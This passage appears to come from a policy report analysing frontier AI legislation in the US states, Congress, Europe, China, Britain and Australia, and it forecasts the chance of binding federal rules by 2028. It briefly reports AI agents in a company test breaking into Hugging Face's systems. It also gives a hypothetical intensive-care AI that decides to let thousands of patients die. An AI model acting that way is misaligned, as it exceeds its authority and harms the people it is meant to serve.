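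New York's RAISE Act became narrower in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its frontier AI bill, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the bill as awaiting signature, with much the same duties as the laws in California and New York. Legislators had finished with it by early summer, before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. It has since become the first American law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts,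 in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). The audit requirement puts Illinois at step 4. Trahan also writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators, though certification does not by itself oblige anyone to hire one.

### Attempts to override the states

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill in the spring of 2025. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, abandoned a compromise because she feared it would still block state laws that protect children. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House later tried to add the ban to a defence bill and failed.

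In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The threat of a court challenge did not stop New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order, but it may have made other governors more cautious.

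### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration that issued the June order had spent more than a year removing rules. It changed its mind at least partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had built and considered too dangerous to release to the public. This helped to inspire an earlier draft of the order, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Trump pulled that draft amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

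The revision cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much like the drafts the industry had complained about.

Besides giving the government this preview, a developer can ask officials whether a model in development is capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered. It can also work with officials to choose which organisations receive the model next, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix weaknesses in their systems early.

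A company that declines to take part breaks no law, and the order contains no penalty. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, decides which models are covered, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warned companies that taking part might become an industry norm. The export controls on Anthropic's models, ten days after the order, made that more likely.

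Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. According to The Next Web, the White House said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it. The score at which a model becomes covered is classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

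Secrecy has an obvious justification, since publishing a test of hacking skills could help hackers. But it also creates the kind of closed venue that Baumgartner and Jones described. Unlike nuclear licensing, the August framework provides no public reports or hearings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company took part or what the government found.

### The federal bills

Congress had proposals for compulsory testing before any of this happened. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, did not pass.

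The proposals of 2026 began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists the draft's reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protections and fines. In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call (2026) that it did not do enough to justify overriding the states.

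Seven weeks later, the two sponsors took out the frontier provisions and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act. The table compares both texts with the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others, two from each party | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
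| Duties | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year, a licensed outside verifier | Safety plans, incident reports, a yearly audit, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Safety plans, incident reports and an outside check |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million a day, with state attorneys general sharing the work | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; officials can suspend a model in an emergency | Officials can block an unsafe model; the company can go to court | Civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model |
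| State law | Bars state laws on AI development for three years | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws | Lets states set stricter rules |
| Status, early December 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan is revising it | Under negotiation, with no text made public by mid-September | Outline only |

The main parts of the FRONTIER Act were already in the June draft, so the Hugging Face attack affected at most the timing and some of the wording. The bill looks like a reaction to the attack because Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the two texts and concludes that the sponsors spent the seven weeks between them closing gaps and tightening deadlines.

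### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on what the model can do and what risks it carries. If the company has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, it must write a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that is licensed by the Commerce Department and can access the company's records at any time.

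The emergency power works in stages:

1. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first.
3. A longer suspension needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
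4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The power to issue these orders puts the bill at step 5, although companies would not need approval for an ordinary release. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would limit improvised restrictions like those of June 2026, unless the government gave a different reason for them.

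Several of the bill's definitions look weak. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and none of the break-ins of 2026 came close to either threshold. Companies must report any "loss of control" of a model, but the bill does not define the phrase, so OpenAI and a regulator might well have disagreed over whether the Medicare breach qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with another proposal, noting that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents count as critical.

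A verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs medicines similarly, but it has trial results to work from, whereas an AI developer could claim enormous future benefits to justify an uncomfortable risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If companies learn to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

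### Who should do the testing?

Negotiators disagree most about who runs the tests. Trahan and Obernolte want licensed private verifiers to run them. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the companies they check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against the ban on state laws, replies that an independent market for such services does not exist yet. It wants the government to run the tests at first and hand them over gradually if good private verifiers appear.

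According to Stan, Senator Amy Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts. The SAFE AI Act would also rely on government evaluators.

The sponsors know that private verifiers might go easy on their clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry, and it could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe and it had not recommended a fix. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. A government testing office might instead lack expertise, as the railway inspectors of the 1840s did, if it cannot hire people who understand frontier models.

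### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the party might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

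Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. The Republicans who led the Senate talks also lose their positions, John Thune as majority leader and Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee.

At least two cross-party groups in the House now have rival plans. Trahan and Obernolte's July bill would override state law, while Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would let states go further than the federal rules. Jacobs calls their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer is also starting a caucus on AI safety with another Democrat, George Whitesides, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran.

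In her December essay, Trahan celebrated the survival of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but her office's summary of the July bill lists those same three laws as its targets. She now considers the original requirements "table stakes" and is revising the bill to put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government order specific repairs or pause a model.

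Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek. The atomic energy committee mostly pressed for more reactors, so the precedent is not entirely reassuring.

Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto any bill. The White House has consistently preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies and a national law that overrides state laws. But it has not always left the companies alone. In June, it kept models from two of them off the open market.

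### What the companies want

The companies' public requests do not always match their lobbying. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Shortly before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked California to treat developers that had signed federal or European agreements as complying with the state's rules, while Anthropic endorsed the bill.

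Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for "strong regulation" in democracies to pace development, and for tighter export controls to slow China. Newsweek reports that he would accept a full pause only if China joined and everyone could verify it. Such rules would burden Anthropic, but they would also bind its competitors. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who is leaving office, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He distrusts the arrangement because technology executives help write the rules and also fund politicians.

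The AI industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation, raised much of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards. According to Hashim, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in November, while the safety groups did well. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. In being this divided, the AI industry resembles the food and drug industries before 1906 more than the railway directors before 1889.

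### Europe, China, Britain and Australia

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The original text had no rules for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament added a chapter on them after ChatGPT came out, and France, Germany and Italy failed in a late attempt to replace the chapter with self-regulation. The Act came into force in August 2024. If a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

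Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order the company to restrict or withdraw a model (step 5). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a separate part of the Act, on AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission did not propose delaying the duties on the most capable models.

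China acted sooner. Its regulators had already written rules on recommendation algorithms and fake video when ChatGPT appeared, and its rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. A company has to pass a security assessment and register before it launches a public chatbot, which amounts to step 5. The government worried mainly about political content, so the rules are strict but not mainly about safety. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported, but these would not affect when a company may release a technology.

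Britain has no law on frontier AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British bill. A compact belongs at step 1 until governments write it into their own laws.

Australia is where an incident has come closest to changing policy. In December 2025 its government dropped a plan for compulsory safeguards and decided to rely on existing law. By November 2026, after the Medicare breach, Information Age reported plans for a crackdown on AI. Ministers reacted strongly even though the breach had minor direct effects, perhaps because the victim was the government itself.

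### Lawsuits

American families have sued AI companies over deaths they blame on chatbots. The best-known early case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother, Megan Garcia, pursue most of her claims, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle in January 2026.

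AI companies may have less protection in court than social media companies did. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot produces its own sentences. The two politicians who wrote the law have said it was not meant to cover chatbot output. Higher courts have not yet settled the question.

Garcia also campaigned for a Californian law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets people harmed by a violation sue (step 3). The law regulates conversations with users and does not affect when a company may release a frontier model.

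### What came before each change

The table lists eleven changes to the rules for AI companies and what seems to have prompted each. It leaves out bills, court cases and restrictions on individual models.

| Change | Step afterwards | What came before it | Followed a focusing event? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 1 | A new capability (ChatGPT) | No |
| China's rules on chatbots, August 2023 | 5 | Earlier rules on algorithms, then ChatGPT | No |
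| Biden's order, October 2023 | 2 | A new capability (ChatGPT) | No |
| European AI Act, August 2024 | 5 | Three years of preparation | No |
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | 1 | An election | No |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 2 | A vetoed bill and an expert report | No |
| California's law on companion chatbots, October 2025 | 3 | Deaths of teenagers | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 2 | A longer bill and California's example | No |
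| Trump's order, June 2026 | 1 | A new capability (Mythos) | No |
| Illinois's audit law, 2026 | 4 | Other states' laws | No |
| White House accord on auditors, September 2026 | 1 | The break-ins disclosed from July | Yes |

Only the September accord clearly followed a focusing event, and it is voluntary. None of the seven binding changes that moved companies up the scale clearly followed a sudden disaster, although the chatbot law responded to deaths that the public learned of one at a time.

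The count depends on what qualifies as a focusing event. Birkland's definition includes events that reveal the possibility of worse harm, and the Mythos model arguably does that, because its maker considers it too dangerous to release. Counting Mythos would raise the total from one to two. Counting ChatGPT as well would raise it to five, but ChatGPT impressed people more than it alarmed them, at least at first.

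So far the record fits Eisner's view of gradual change better than the conventional answer. Legislators reused one another's texts, and California and New York both enacted weaker versions of the bills their legislatures had first passed. But frontier AI had produced hardly any focusing events before July 2026, so the laws passed by then are little evidence of how legislators respond to one. By early December, less than five months had passed since Hugging Face's announcement, whereas Congress took about eight months to act on the elixir deaths.

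## When frontier AI oversight might tighten: building a forecast

Campaigners and researchers were arguing about events like the Hugging Face attack well before it happened. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI harm short of catastrophe that might persuade governments to act. Anyone forecasting AI law has to take a position in this argument, because that position determines how to weigh the next accident against the bills already in Congress.

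### Do warning shots lead to law?

The hopeful view applies Kingdon's idea of policy windows to AI. On this view, politicians ignore the danger while it seems abstract, but after a concrete incident they pass whatever experts have ready. Some campaigners have openly hoped for such an incident. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, as saying "I hope this year we get a warning shot".

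The newsletter looks at which past crises led to treaties. Chernobyl is the best example. The explosion in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. They could move that fast because the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff who could draft a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. Scientists first warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of a hole over Antarctica, and by then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Covid-19 did far more damage than any of these, but the pandemic agreement of 2025 took over three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement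 and does not include the United States.

These are a few famous cases, and a treaty is harder to get than a national law. But the cases fit the national histories, in which a shock mattered most where an institution and a proposal already existed. AI has many bills but no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a shock seems more likely to produce national laws than a treaty.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks hoping for a disaster is callous and waiting for one is a mistake. In her example, an AI that runs intensive-care machines decides the patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update, while some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore argues that a disaster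 works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means, so campaigners should explain the danger now.

The historical cases support her view that an explanation is needed, but give less support to her view that the public must be informed. FDA officials turned the elixir deaths into a case for a new law within weeks, although Cavers thought most Americans knew little about the issue. Americans were very well prepared for Three Mile Island. The Option Space notes that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. The public turned against new plants, but Congress still did little. Whether officials, congressional staff and reporters have an explanation ready for the first few weeks seems to matter more than how much the public knows.

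In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that a useful shock will arrive. He expects safeguards to stop amateurs from doing small amounts of harm, so the first serious misuse may come from a well-resourced group and be very large. Job losses may build up too slowly to make headlines, and he argues that near misses rarely become national news. The Hugging Face attack did become national news, and AI then rose on the public's list of priorities, so Leicht may have underestimated how much attention a near miss can get. But the clearest policy response was a voluntary accord, so he may still be right to doubt that such events will change the law.

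He also warns that people may discover AI's role too late. An AI-assisted cyberattack looks at first like any other, and scientists can argue for years about where a pandemic came from. A late discovery can still open a policy window if somebody has a reason to publicise it. Thalidomide is a partial example, since Kefauver's staff revived the story months after the drug was withdrawn.

Leicht's other two arguments have mixed support. He thinks a shock could draw attention to the wrong subject, such as faked videos, and leave the larger dangers unaddressed. Armagh fits this well, since Parliament ordered better brakes but not safer couplings. He also thinks the first shock will matter most, because everyone will have taken a position by the time of the second. Testimony on nuclear power did harden that way. But Congress passed a weak steamboat law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852, and it rewrote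 drug law twice after 1906.

Others in AI safety think that concern can grow enough to tighten oversight without a disaster. They point to how quickly worry spread in 2026, and they argue that politicians have a personal reason to act early if AI could kill them too. Legislators can act without a disaster, as they did with the American coupler law of 1893, the European AI Act and the state laws on frontier AI. The argument from self-interest is weaker, because in 1946 the American and Soviet governments both proposed giving up atomic weapons but could not agree how. Americans have also distrusted social media companies for eight years without getting a general federal law.

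### A formula

Each of these views could be right about some laws, so a forecast should allow both for gradual change and for shocks. It needs three inputs:

- *b* is the yearly rate at which the law tightens without a shock.
- *r* is the yearly rate of focusing events.
- *q* is the conversion rate, the share of those events that lead to tightening.

Shocks therefore bring about *r* × *q* tightenings a year, and the total rate is *b* + *rq*. The chance of at least one tightening within *T* years is:

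1 − exp(−(*b* + *rq*)*T*)

Here exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals, each with a small chance of a new rule. Multiplying the chances of no new rule in each interval gives exp(−(*b* + *rq*)*T*). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one new rule during the period.

The table shows how much the result depends on the conversion rate when *b* is 0.1, *r* is 0.5 and *T* is two years.

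| *q* | Total yearly rate | Chance within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 55% |

These inputs illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Two people who agreed about everything except the conversion rate could give forecasts of 26 and 55 percent.

### Better inputs

A precise target for the United States forecast could also be a binding federal rule that covers frontier developers in general and lifts federal law above step 1 by the end of 2028. An order against a single company would not count. The new Congress sits for almost exactly the forecast period, so *T* is 2.

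The past four years give a starting point for *b*. Biden's reporting rule was the only binding federal change that moved frontier developers up the scale, so the rate for all such changes is 0.25 a year. Congress passed no such law. Counting zero events as half an event, a common statistical convention, gives a rate of about 0.12 a year for legislation alone.

The next two years will differ from that period because Democrats will control both chambers. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported in November that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set rules quickly. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

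Congress could avoid the veto by pairing federal AI rules with something the White House wants, a national law that overrides state laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the midterms, argues that a ban on state AI laws would probably need real federal rules attached to win enough votes, but that the most likely outcome is no deal. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 for *b* allows for either outcome.

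Shocks are easier to estimate when near misses and disasters are counted separately. The Hugging Face attack is the only near miss since 2022 that comes close to Birkland's definition, but agents are now doing far more work, so 0.5 to 2 near misses a year seems plausible. Few near misses change the law, and 2 to 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share that do. The partial meltdown near Detroit led to no statute, and the Browns Ferry fire led only to agency rules.

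The best evidence on disasters comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance of it coming by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 percent by 2031, or 3 to 4 percent a year, though the experts answered before they knew about the break-ins. A smaller disaster, such as one that killed ten people, could also be a focusing event, so the range should extend to 10 percent a year.

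Medicines are the nearest comparison for the conversion rate after a disaster. Of the four American drug disasters described earlier, from the ginger extract of 1930 to thalidomide, two led to statutes, and one of those statutes moved the industry up the scale. But after 1938 drugs were already at step 5 and had little room to move up. Federal law on frontier AI has a lot of room, and several bills are ready. A conversion rate of 30 to 70 percent is defensible, though four well-remembered disasters are thin evidence.

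| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tightening without a shock, per year | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Near misses per year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of near misses that lead to tightening | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Disasters per year | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of disasters that lead to tightening | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Total yearly rate** | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| **Chance of tightening by the end of 2028** | 21% | 42% | 68% |

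It is unlikely that all the low inputs are right, or that all the high ones are, so a fair range is 30 to 60 percent. In the middle column, nearly three-quarters of the total rate comes from gradual change, because disasters are rare. A disaster early in 2027 would raise the middle forecast from 42 to about 70 percent.

Most of the pending federal proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model, which suggests a strict rule, but California and New York both weakened their bills before enacting them. The assumption here, based on judgement, is that three-quarters of the possible federal rules would reach at least step 3, just over half would reach step 4, and two-fifths would reach step 5. Each row of the table includes the rows below it.

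| Binding federal rule by the end of 2028 | Chance | Main consideration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 2 or higher (compulsory disclosure) | 30–60% | Nearly every serious bill includes it, and the largest companies already publish safety frameworks |
| Step 3 or higher (duties enforced after harm) | 20–45% | A duty of care was the part of the Kids Online Safety Act that House Republicans removed |
| Step 4 or higher (compulsory outside testing) | 15–35% | Illinois requires audits, but negotiators in Congress disagree about who should do the testing |
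| Step 5 or higher (power to block release) | 10–25% | The White House opposes compulsory licensing but has held models back itself |
| Step 6 (moratorium) | Under 3% | No cross-party bill proposes one |

The states are easier to predict. Three of them have passed laws on frontier developers since September 2025. Averaged over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.75 a year, which implies a 78 percent chance of at least one more by the end of 2028. At the recent pace, another would be almost certain. A range of 80 to 95 percent seems right, unless Congress overrides the states first.

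### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that shocks arrive independently, but they don't. The break-ins of 2026 came close together, probably because several companies were testing similar agents at the same time. Suppose near misses average one a year. The chance of at least one within two years is 86 percent if they are independent, but only 39 percent if they come in groups of four, with one group every four years on average. Later incidents in a group also surprise people less, so eight incidents in a year are not eight separate chances of a new law.

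The formula also holds the rates constant, although elections change them. Giving each period its own rate easily fixes this. A year at 0.15 followed by a year at 0.40, for example, gives the same 42 percent as the middle column. Allowing for repeal is harder. The formula gives the chance that a rule appears at some point, which is higher than the chance that one appears and lasts. Biden's reporting rule would have counted as a success, though it lasted only 15 months.

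The hardest problem is that *b* and *q* overlap. A bill that already has enough votes may pass soon after an accident that had little to do with it, as nearly happened with Europe's crypto rules and FTX. An analyst who credits the accident with the law will set *q* too high for the next accident. If the analyst also includes the law in *b*, the forecast counts it twice. It would be easy to make this mistake with the FRONTIER Act, since most of its text was written before the attack it seems to respond to.

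### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI changes much faster than trains did, so bills drafted before a shock should be less useful when it comes. The brakes that inspectors recommended in 1877 were still the right ones in 1889, but a two-year-old AI bill may define dangerous models by a computing threshold that no longer identifies them. Faster progress should also bring more shocks. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that it raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt.

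Rivalry with China works mostly against safety rules, much as fear of Soviet reactors helped the nuclear industry in 1954. But it can also lead to restrictions on foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive against Anthropic as an escalation in the use of export controls. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had lifted the restrictions. An administration that can impose and lift such restrictions under an existing law has less need for a new one. Officials also used powers they already had after Gelsinger's death, and Congress did nothing.

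Harm from AI can also be hard to trace. FDA staff could follow bottles of the elixir from one factory to every pharmacy, but the public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI admitted it. If an AI system disrupted a financial market, investigators would have to work out how much the model's behaviour, the customer's instructions and any outside attack had each contributed. This difficulty lowers the conversion rate and gives companies much control over what the public finds out. Leicht recommends investing in ways to quickly identify AI's role in crimes and disasters. That would probably raise the chances of a law more than another general campaign about risk.

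Some AI companies have asked for rules, which railway directors seldom did. Concern about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, had led to government restrictions, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic said the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. The Constellation page also links to a report that Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems. Requests like these make gradual change more likely. The stablecoin law of 2025 passed partly because crypto companies wanted official approval. But companies ask for rules they can accept, and they can change their minds, as OpenAI's chief executive did about licensing.

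The last difference concerns the strictness scale itself. A new medicine does little harm before anyone takes it, so controlling its sale controls most of the danger. An AI company can use a model internally for months before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company test, so a power to block release would not have stopped them. Some politicians have noticed this, and a letter of 19 November from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) suggests considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human control. That would be a step 6 rule for one activity inside the companies, even if they could still sell every finished product.

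### What other forecasters expect

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of exactly this outcome, but several come close. Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money, so a contract's price shows roughly how likely traders think an event is. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* records Kalshi's rules and prices on 3 June 2026, and its *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* does the same for Polymarket. Earlier prices come from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*.

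Metaculus combines volunteers' predictions without betting. Its figure for 2026 comes from its page *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and a play-money copy on Manifold, under the same title, gives the question's terms. Two other Metaculus pages, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) and *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), give its figures for a longer question that runs to the end of Trump's term. A second play-money market on Manifold, *Will the US enact AI regulation*, covers licensing.

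| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi | A bill becomes law that forbids the creation of products using large language models, limits their training, prevents certain uses, or specifically restricts trade in them with foreigners | 1 January 2027 | 32% in mid-March 2026, 17% on 3 June |
| Polymarket | A bill becomes law that forbids creating or releasing specific AI systems, limits training, prevents certain uses, or requires human oversight | 31 December 2026 | 30% in mid-May 2026, 9% on 3 June |
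| Metaculus, 2026 | A law or executive order puts at least one new safety requirement on a private AI developer or deployer, because of the model's general capability | 31 December 2026 | 21% in late July 2026 |
| Manifold, licensing | A statute or final agency rule makes licensing or vetting compulsory for models like Mythos | End of 2026 | About 35% in June 2026 |
| Metaculus, 2029 | A "federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" | 20 January 2029 | 35% in August 2025, 25% in November 2025 |
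| Forecasting Research Institute | The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 2028, 2030 and 2034 | 25%, 50% and 75% in May–June 2026 |

The terms of each forecasting question matter as much as the market prices. A federal disclosure law like California's would tighten oversight, but it would probably not count on Kalshi or Polymarket. A law that barred chatbots from some uses with children might count on both without affecting frontier developers. Metaculus's question for 2026 fits frontier oversight better, because it counts incident reporting and risk assessments but excludes rules about a particular application. The experts' question could be met by one government restricting one model. But the order against Anthropic two days after the survey closed did not count, because the models were already on the market.

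The betting markets were also tiny. Kalshi's contract had $31 of trades in the day before ClearMarket copied it. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows Polymarket's price falling seven points in a day on a listed volume of about $151. One person with a few hundred dollars could have moved either price, so the fall between spring and June is weak evidence that anyone had learned anything new.

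Running the formula backwards converts each forecast into a two-year probability, so they can be compared. Polymarket's 9 percent covered 211 days, which implies a yearly rate of about 0.16 and a 28 percent chance over two years. Kalshi's 17 percent implies 47 percent over two years. The longer Metaculus question stood at 25 percent with more than three years to run, which implies 16 percent over two years. The range of 30 to 60 percent is higher than most of these figures, mainly because all the forecasts predate the midterm elections and most predate the disclosure of the break-ins. If those events changed little, a figure between 15 and 30 percent would be better.

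Cautious forecasts of federal AI legislation have been right before. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, forecasters estimated the chance that a bill regulating AI would become law before 2026. Their consensus was 1 percent in early December 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* shows that the equivalent Polymarket contract ended at zero.

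### Signs to watch in 2027

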